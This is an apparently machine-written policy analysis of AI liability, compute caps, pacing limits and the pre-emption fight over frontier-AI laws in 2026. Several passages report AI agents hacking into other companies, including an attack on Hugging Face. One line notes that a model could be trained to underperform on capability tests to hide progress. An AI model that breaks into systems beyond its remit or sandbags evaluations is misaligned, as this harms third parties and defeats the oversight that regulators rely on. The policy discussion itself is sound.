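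Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, since Weil's main argument is that developers should pay for such unknown dangers. Member states may depart from the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany mostly keeps it.

Otherwise, member states may not make the directive's rules stricter or weaker, but they can still hold companies liable on other grounds. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives the example of national laws that make operators strictly liable for damage from genetically modified organisms. A government could arguably pass a similar law for frontier AI.

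By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their laws, and twelve other countries had drafts. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait, because an EU directive does not by itself bind private companies.

### American bills and lawsuits

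The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so victims rely mainly on state tort law. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. A Rhode Island bill from the same year came closer to Weil's proposal. It would have made developers strictly liable in some cases for harm a model caused to people who were not using it.

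Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by U.S. senators of both parties to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, also has a liability provision. Winshell reported that California dropped liability provisions before it passed SB 53.

Courts may settle some of these questions first. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks in September, before California's attorney general filed his own. Anthropic has warned that liability for the actions of autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

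The clearest ruling so far came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed that reasoning. In October Kahn noted that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy, so anyone with an unpaid claim against it must now compete with its other creditors.

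## Caps on compute and on the pace of development

A compute cap has to be set much more accurately than the thresholds now in force, because it forbids training runs, while they only trigger duties. A cap that is too low would prevent a harmless model from being built, whereas a low threshold only makes its developer write some unnecessary documents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the legal research group LawAI, treats computation as a proxy for a model's risk. A rough proxy can be good enough for deciding which developers have duties and still be a poor guide to what they can safely build.

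### Proposals for a cap

An early proposal, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have countries agree on a limit on computation and ban the development of any AI system above it. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Google passed that total in 2022 with its PaLM model, so this cap would stop companies from training new frontier models, although people could keep using current ones.

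A single country could also adopt a cap, either in a statute or through an agency, which could change the number more quickly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof) favours adjustable limits, such as a cap that rises at a rate officials can alter. Nobody knows in advance when a slowdown would help most, and a complete pause that came too early would be used up at a time when safety work achieved less. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point about the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023, comparing safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

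### Counting chips

Regulators can't easily observe a training run, but they can look for the equipment it requires. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Inspectors can find large data centres, governments can keep chips from particular buyers, and both can measure how much computation the chips provide. A few companies also control the supply of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

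The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to use this control. Governments can restrict where AI hardware goes, or have manufacturers change its design so that the chips help with monitoring. Under a full system, each chip might enter a register when it left the factory. Owners would report sales, and inspectors would compare the register with the chips in data centres. Companies that rent out computing power would report any customer whose use approached the cap. SB 1047 would have placed a similar duty on these companies, but SB 53 does not.

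A register would have to include chips that companies have already sold, some of which are hard to trace. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether he had counted every chip shipped to Megaspeed, as he had told a reporter earlier that year.

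Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they were used for, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need records of what the chips ran, which could expose private data and trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on compute can threaten privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power.

### Why most advocates want an international agreement

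A national cap would not bind foreign developers, and a company might move its training to a country without one. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress and favours a slowdown. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause American research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek a deal with China. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

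Others think the United States can slow down first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which is a more durable advantage than a lead of a few months in research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies train partly on the output of American models and the methods they could steal would be less advanced. However, the advantage in computing power depends on export controls that the Megaspeed allegations call into question, and Chinese companies gain less from imitation as they catch up.

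### What a fixed cap buys after two years

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer that stayed within a cap of 10^26 operations could, after two years, train a model that would originally have taken 36 times as many, or 3.6 × 10^27.

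To keep capability constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its level each year, or by about 14% a month.

| Years after the start | What a fixed cap of 10^26 buys, at the original efficiency | Cap needed to hold capability still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A falling cap is also harder to enforce. If ten thousand chips need four months to reach 10^26, by the end of the second year 280 chips could reach the lower cap in the same four months. Inspectors who began by watching a few enormous data centres would have to find clusters of a few hundred chips, which far more organisations can afford. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which is meant to prevent this. In the United States, such a restriction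 would raise the same free-speech problem that Mark and Scher saw in classifying AI research.

The sixfold figure is an estimate, and the rate could change. If efficiency only tripled each year, a fixed cap would allow nine times as much effective compute after two years, rather than 36 times. The cap might also slow efficiency gains, because researchers discover better methods partly by running large experiments. But users can get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, and a cap on training would not count that computation.

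A fixed cap would still slow a developer down. If Tarn, the imaginary company from earlier sections, would otherwise have tripled its training computation each year, that growth and the gains in efficiency would together multiply its effective computation by 18 a year. Under a fixed cap, efficiency gains alone would multiply it by six. After two years, the effective computation of Tarn's largest training run would be a ninth of what it would have been without the cap.

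### Kaplan's figures and the case for limiting research

A cap of 10^26 might have restricted Anthropic very little. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less computation than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He also said that public estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high. CSIS used public estimates when it counted three models above 10^26.

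Kaplan's figures are also a problem for compute thresholds. SB 53 and RAISE don't treat a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, however capable it is. If his totals include the fine-tuning that counts toward that threshold, Anthropic could release most of its 2026 models without the report that both laws require for a new frontier model.

Supporters of limits on computation can answer that the final training run uses only part of a developer's compute. Researchers test many ideas on smaller models first, and they increasingly use AI agents to design and run the experiments. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on the total compute used for research could therefore constrain a company even if all its models stay below 10^26 operations.

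Computation is also easier to measure than capability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, argues that experts have no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. While researchers work on better tests, a regulator can at least check how many chips a developer uses and for how long.

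### From caps to pacing

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about the speed of automated AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues take that phrase to mean influencing when AI above a given level of capability is developed, which a government could do without limiting the size of any training run.

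By September Amodei had also called for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk also supported the call. But in November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out.

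The day before, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project had published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a detailed proposal under which companies would disclose how they use their computing power and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% on research into more capable models, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, such as safety. A cap would limit the first share, and the company could use the rest of its computing power for customers or safety work. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of recursive self-improvement by about a year, which they consider too short to make it safe.

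The cap would apply to a share of computing power, so the permitted amount would grow with the company. If the company in the example doubled its total computing power every year, 15% of the total would equal the amount it originally used for research after just over two years, even without any gain in efficiency.

The audit would also be difficult. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a database that records the chip-hours each job used and details such as its user, model and data. They accept that companies determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, and estimate that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. Small errors matter when the cap is low, because a company that hid research worth 6% of its computing power on top of a permitted 15% would be doing 40% more than the rule allowed.

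### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and prefers a legal limit on how soon a company can use a new model for research. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, which would involve no human intervention or understanding. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. He would still let companies use AI for routine tasks, such as writing code to filter data, as they have long done.

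Lifland supports the idea but expects a modest effect. In his group's model, a wait of this length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they indicate how the options compare. Delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days.

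Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the promise wholly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when it needs to stop the car.

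In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find a cap on research compute and a waiting period before deployment about equally good, with a slight preference for the cap. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap would take effect at once and the waiting period would do more over the long term.

The Institute for Progress would make any limit conditional. Regulators would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to less dangerous work, such as new applications. This avoids slowing harmless research, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed a threshold.

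### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have proposed limits on the pace of AI development in the draft SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). They released an outline on 19 November 2026. The text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The sponsors want comments on this discussion draft before they introduce a bill.

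The draft starts from the common model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties for violations. Under the draft, states could adopt stronger protections.

It then adds nearly every alternative to the common model. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Anthropic already gives outside evaluators similar access voluntarily, and Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models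 took against third parties, which would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

CAISI, the federal testing office, would be able to order companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on inputs such as computation, and then to adhere to those limits. It could also require them to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

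CAISI would have to choose between a limit on capabilities and a limit on inputs. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger directly, but officials would need a reliable way to measure growth, and a developer could hide progress by training a model to do badly on the tests. A limit on inputs is easier to check but, like any fixed cap, would restrict capabilities less as algorithms improved. The oversight rule might be the simplest to apply to a specific decision, for instance by requiring a person to approve each new training run, but someone who approved hundreds of proposals a day without understanding them would provide little control.

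Most of the measures would start 18 months after the draft became law, though the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. If the draft became law on 1 July 2027, most of the companies' duties would begin in January 2029. At the sixfold annual rate, a given amount of computation would by then do about 15 times as much as when the law passed. CAISI needs some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Congress could set an earlier start for simpler duties, such as reporting how much computation goes to research.

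### Senator Sanders's proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence outright. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that senators of both parties expected no progress on the bill or on two other AI bills (*Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*).

A ban on superintelligence would let developers keep improving weaker systems, and it would not loosen as algorithms improved. But enforcing it requires a test for something nobody has yet built. If officials could identify superintelligence only in a finished model, the ban would come too late to prevent its creation, so they would need an earlier warning sign, such as a level of computation, a test score or how much of the research AI was running. A ban would therefore probably need some of the same measurements as a cap on compute or a limit on pace.

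### From a duty to publish to a speed limit

Each of these limits requires information that SB 53 and RAISE don't make companies publish. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every method of pacing short of switching off the chips depends on audited records of how companies use them. Even a waiting period needs such records, because a company could break it by running the new model on unmonitored chips. In October, ARI proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A legislature could add either kind of disclosure to an existing framework law without limiting compute or the pace of development.

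Some frameworks also limit the pace of development in a basic way. OpenAI, for example, promises to halt development at its highest threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The pacing clause in the SAFE AI Act is similar, since a company would "specify" a bound and then "adhere" to it. The wording would seem to let the company propose its own number, though CAISI could presumably reject one that was too generous.

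A limit on the pace of research may achieve little if only one company adopts it. A good filter makes Tarn's own model safer whatever its competitors do, but if Tarn halves its pace of research, they may build the same dangerous model a few months later, and Tarn will have lost customers for a short delay. That gives each company a reason to set itself a generous limit, or to loosen a strict one later, as SB 53 allows and as Anthropic did with its voluntary promises to pause. Companies can't easily solve this by agreeing on a common limit, because competition law restricts such agreements. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

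A limit on the pace of development would rely on much of the same reporting as a developer's duty to follow its own framework. It is a different sort of rule because an authority has to set the limit, or at least be able to refuse a weak one, and apply it to every leading developer. The SAFE AI Act would give that job to a federal office, while a proposal in California would let the state cap recursive self-improvement.

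## Whether the common model keeps the alternatives out

By early December 2026, American politicians had proposed every main alternative to the publish-and-follow duty, from licences to limits on the pace of research, but few had become law. Illinois had enacted a compulsory audit and California a voluntary scheme for private verifiers. The federal government had held back some models through export controls and requests. No American statute required a licence for a frontier model, made its developer strictly liable for a catastrophe or capped computation.

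A framework law could make stricter rules harder to pass, even if politicians remain free to propose them. The CSIS comparison raised this stronger kind of lock-in as a possibility. It might happen because companies have invested in one way of complying, because complying with one set of rules counts as complying with another, because regulators learn only how to read documents, or because legislators think they have dealt with the problem. Congress could also turn the common model into a legal limit on what states can require.

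### Money already spent on compliance

A company that has built a department around its framework might resist a rule that makes the department's work useless. Its resistance should depend on how much of the work it can reuse. Suppose that a licence application would take $12 million of work, $8 million of which Tarn, the imaginary company from earlier sections, already does for its framework. The licence would cost Tarn another $4 million, instead of the full $12 million it would have cost if no law had ever required a framework. Tarn could reuse hardly any of the work to comply with a compute cap, so past spending should make companies readier to accept audits and licences than caps.

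OpenAI's request in August 2026 fits this pattern. OpenAI had already written a framework for SB 53, and it asked California to extend the law to unreleased models rather than replace it. But OpenAI was also responding to a scandal, and no company has published figures showing how much its compliance costs affect its lobbying.

### Rules that count as other rules

SB 53 and RAISE let a developer report safety incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's own, if the state has designated that rule as equivalent or stricter. This clause can't do much harm to the alternatives because it covers only incident reports, and a less strict federal rule would not qualify.

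A safe harbour would be more serious, because it could block strict liability directly, but neither state's law contains one. The EU Code comes closer, since signatories use it to show they comply with the AI Act. However, the AI Office can still investigate a signatory and order it to reduce a risk.

### Regulators who mostly receive documents

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk, which *SB 53* exempts from the state's public records law. Handling these reports doesn't teach the office's staff to test a model. Legislators could later cite the staff's inexperience as a reason not to give the office a harder job.

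In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) sees a problem of this kind in all three states. He thinks Illinois designed its audit well but has far too few staff to run a technical auditing programme for companies elsewhere. He also doubts that a financial regulator in New York could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. He proposes starting to build federal capacity at once, because doing so takes much longer than a few months. He argues that administering a modest disclosure law gives an agency a reason to hire the experts that a stricter law would require.

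So far, lack of capacity has changed the stricter proposals more than it has prevented them. California's November plan and two of the three main bills in Congress would have private verifiers do much of the testing.

### A question that seemed closed

In mid-2026 there was good evidence that legislators had given up on some alternatives. CSIS, whose analysis covered events up to June, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that followed industry practice had passed. It reported that support had fallen for the "kill switch", SB 1047's requirement that a developer be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one.

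Three months later, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to work out how to require a kill switch. The agents' break-ins in July had changed his position. Legislators had not closed the question permanently, but they may have needed a serious incident to reopen it. A framework law that works this way delays stricter rules until something has gone wrong.

### Built-in ways to change course

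SB 53's review clause is weak because only the legislature can adopt the updated definitions that a state department recommends each year. The clause played no part in the events of 2026.

DIGIT's rulemaking power in New York could do more, but by December the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. Bullock warns that a New York agency may face constitutional as well as practical limits on regulating companies in California.

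Published frameworks also show where disclosure rules are weak. Bullock points to xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safeguards in cursory terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more under the current law. Anyone can compare xAI's framework with those of its competitors, which makes it a good argument for minimum standards. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would have ordered officials to write such standards.

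### From a floor to a ceiling

Of these pressures, only pre-emption can make a stricter state law void. Suppose Congress required safety frameworks nationally, and California then required Tarn to screen every answer for biological-weapons material. Tarn would have to obey both laws if the federal one set only a minimum, but if it pre-empted stricter state rules, Tarn could ignore California's and delete the filter from its framework. The federal duty to publish and follow a framework could be worded identically in both cases.

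Congress first considered pre-emption without any national rules to replace the state laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*.

Late that year the White House considered a federal disclosure rule instead. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, an account of a leaked text, quotes the draft as calling SB 53 a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law", so the law's modesty evidently did not protect it. The draft called on the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. According to CSIS, the order that Trump signed in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and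 outlined limits on federal funding for some states. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned.

By June 2026 the idea of a national framework duty also had support from industry. OpenAI published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism". According to Khan (2026), Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law under this plan.

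### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft of the Great American AI Act in the same week. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that they wanted one national standard to replace protections that existed "only in a handful of states". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 by making their main requirements national.

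Bullock found that the draft copied passages almost verbatim from SB 53, but it also went well beyond that law. It would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks. Every large developer would have had to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. No state requires an outsider to make that judgement. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing office, which had $15 million, and would have let state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the federal government.

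In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft's definition of development included training and deciding before release whether a model was safe enough. Bullock expected courts to judge a state law by its effect, not its wording. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do. By that reasoning, a state could not have preserved a licence requirement or a training cap by rewriting it as a rule about sales. The draft preserved product liability and other common-law claims, so courts could still have developed stricter liability.

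Bullock was mainly concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because Congress might never replace it with anything stronger. He would have accepted a narrower exchange, in which states gave up their rules on transparency, audits and incidents for stronger federal versions.

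The sponsors intended the three-year limit to force Congress to return to the subject, but three years is a long time in AI given how quickly algorithms improve. Trahan's office also compared the draft with the Clean Air Act. The comparison works for joint enforcement by state and federal officials, but an important difference is that the Act generally lets states set stricter limits on factories than the federal ones.

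The plan quickly drew opposition. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thought the plan's pre-emption clause was too broad.

### The FRONTIER Act in July

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in a new bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It was introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the bill limits pre-emption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, and incident reporting. It names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. Public Knowledge then changed sides and called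 the bill the best proposal so far, according to her office's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

Under that wording, a state might still have been able to require a licence or cap training, since the list includes neither. A company would probably have argued that any such scheme depends on tests and reports, which the list does include. The bill would clearly have ended the audit in Illinois.

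In exchange, large developers would have faced minimum requirements for their frameworks, an annual compliance audit and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day breach could have cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated it as a single violation. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have needed a verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

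The Commerce Secretary could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lasted up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. No other federal official could have restricted a model on those grounds. This would have protected companies from another improvised order like the one against Anthropic in June, but it would also have prevented the government from using the method that had brought it closest to licensing.

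ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that pre-emption would have begun immediately, with no end date, while the market for verification would have taken years to build. Had the bill become law on 1 January 2027, New York's framework duty would have been pre-empted on the day it took effect. The Commerce Department would have had until 30 June to write rules for licensing verifiers, and it could not have licensed any until the rules were written. ARI also disliked the bill's test for acceptable risk, under which a model's expected benefits had to outweigh its catastrophic risk and the developer made the first assessment.

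The bill was also less adaptable than it looked. Officials could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. If Jared Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's models are typical, a growing number of frontier models would have fallen outside the federal rules, and states could not have regulated them on the three pre-empted subjects. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors had also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections.

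### The Senate talks and the coalition letter

The House did not vote on the bill that summer. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

Talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar produced the Senate draft that would have combined a power to block models with pre-emption. As Stan described it, the draft would also have required developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and would have let them challenge a block in federal court.

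On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they ask Congress to have the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. They also call for compulsory independent evaluations and a federal floor that states could build on. They argue that transparency will keep falling short without binding standards.

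The signatories included Encode AI, which had sponsored SB 53, and Alex Bores, who had sponsored RAISE in the New York Assembly. Both had worked to pass framework laws but were now saying that such laws were not enough, so they did not regard the matter as settled. Public Knowledge signed too, although it also endorsed the July bill, which would have limited what states could add.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

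Anthropic said that its draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, represented policies it had promoted since June (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). The draft used thresholds much like those in the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. California uses them to decide which dangers a framework must address, while Anthropic's draft allowed a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on that scale.

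To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have decided every question without deferring to the department or to the outside evaluators. The court would have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Encode's Nathan Calvin, quoted by Hashim, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. A judge would presumably have heard about that harm anyway, since the department had to prove the risk, but the wording still favoured the developer.

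Like the July bill, the draft would have displaced SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. It would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending an AI model because of catastrophic risk, which would have removed much of the room that the July bill seemed to leave for state licences and shutdown orders. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, and only Congress could have strengthened the rules. A company that wanted to turn the common model into a lasting limit on regulation would need clauses much like these.

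Anthropic had some grounds for wanting a court involved, because four months earlier the government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market without giving a specific reason. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the July bill on security, containment failures and automated AI research. But he argues that the company put protection from arbitrary officials ahead of protecting the public from dangerous models.

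Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Stanciuc (2026) also reported the planned revision in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, and that some newer ideas, such as those on pacing, were not ready for legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for.

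Anthropic's position had changed since 2025, though less than it may seem. The moratorium it opposed would have removed state laws and replaced them with almost nothing, while its own draft offered national rules in return.

### Trahan's revised bill

By 4 December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act to leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would also leave them in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The revised FRONTIER Act still lets the government block dangerous models and relies on private verifiers, but it has no binding federal safety standards.

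| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Stricter state rules on frameworks and audits | State licences or caps on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, replaced in July | Barred for three years | Probably barred for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Introduced, not enacted | Barred with no end date | Not clearly covered |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked; Anthropic promised changes | Barred | Suspensions barred |
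| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Allowed | Allowed |

The bills' sponsors probably had several reasons to leave out pre-emption. The July incidents had made weak federal rules harder to defend, Democrats had won the midterm elections, and California was preparing stricter standards that pre-emption would have blocked. Critics of Anthropic's draft had also just shown how unpopular pre-emption was among safety groups.

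Dropping pre-emption may weaken support for the revised bill. Obernolte, who had wanted for years to override state laws, was not formally a sponsor, though Trahan said they were still talking. The White House also asked for pre-emption in March, so the president may be reluctant to sign a bill without it, and negotiators could restore it to win his signature. In 2026 the common model remained a minimum that states could exceed because no federal bill passed, which is weaker evidence than if Congress had voted on pre-emption and rejected it.

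### California returns to SB 1047

Newsom signed his order on 18 September. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), he gave two agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. The recommendations were to cover outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the frameworks that SB 53 already requires, a kill switch, and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. The order itself did not impose any of these duties on companies.

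The agencies' report came out on 18 November. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent organisations would test and verify models throughout training, development and release. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and in an emergency the state could order an immediate shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement.

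These recommendations would end the common model's central feature, that developers choose most of the content of their frameworks. Companies could still write frameworks, but they would have to meet the state's standard and satisfy someone outside the company that they had. The baseline would also apply to every developer, which answers Newsom's objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 that the bill covered only the largest models.

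The state would hold the power to impose a cap in reserve, for use once automated research created a material risk of catastrophe, according to a passage of the report quoted in AI Special Session's campaign page *Newsom*. "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," the report states. This is less drastic than some reactions suggested. Charlie Bullock, for example, described the report as including a ban on recursive self-improvement. The campaigners want legislators to impose a cap now, because the danger may become clear too late.

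Newsom had suggested a special session of the legislature to act on the recommendations, but he leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office. He said companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and that public trust would have to come from verification, "not pinky promises" (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). Newsom asked Congress to adopt the plan or treat it as a floor.

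None of this is law. Legislators already removed audits from SB 53 once, and the companies that opposed them then will have a chance to oppose the new bill. The threat of a governor's veto shaped both SB 53 and RAISE, but Becerra's pledge makes that less likely to happen again.

### The case that disclosure caused delay

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Almost 27 months later, state agencies were recommending much of what the bill would have required. In between, California adopted a disclosure law, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company. On this reading, the disclosure law let Newsom and other politicians say they had acted on public concern without confronting the industry, and stronger rules were proposed again only after the failure they were meant to prevent.

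The dates support part of this argument. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, so the disclosure law cannot have caused the veto, though the prospect of a milder law may have made it easier. Without SB 53, Newsom might have signed a stricter bill in 2025, but he had just rejected one and Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, so California was at least as likely to have ended up with no law.

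### The case that disclosure came first for a reason

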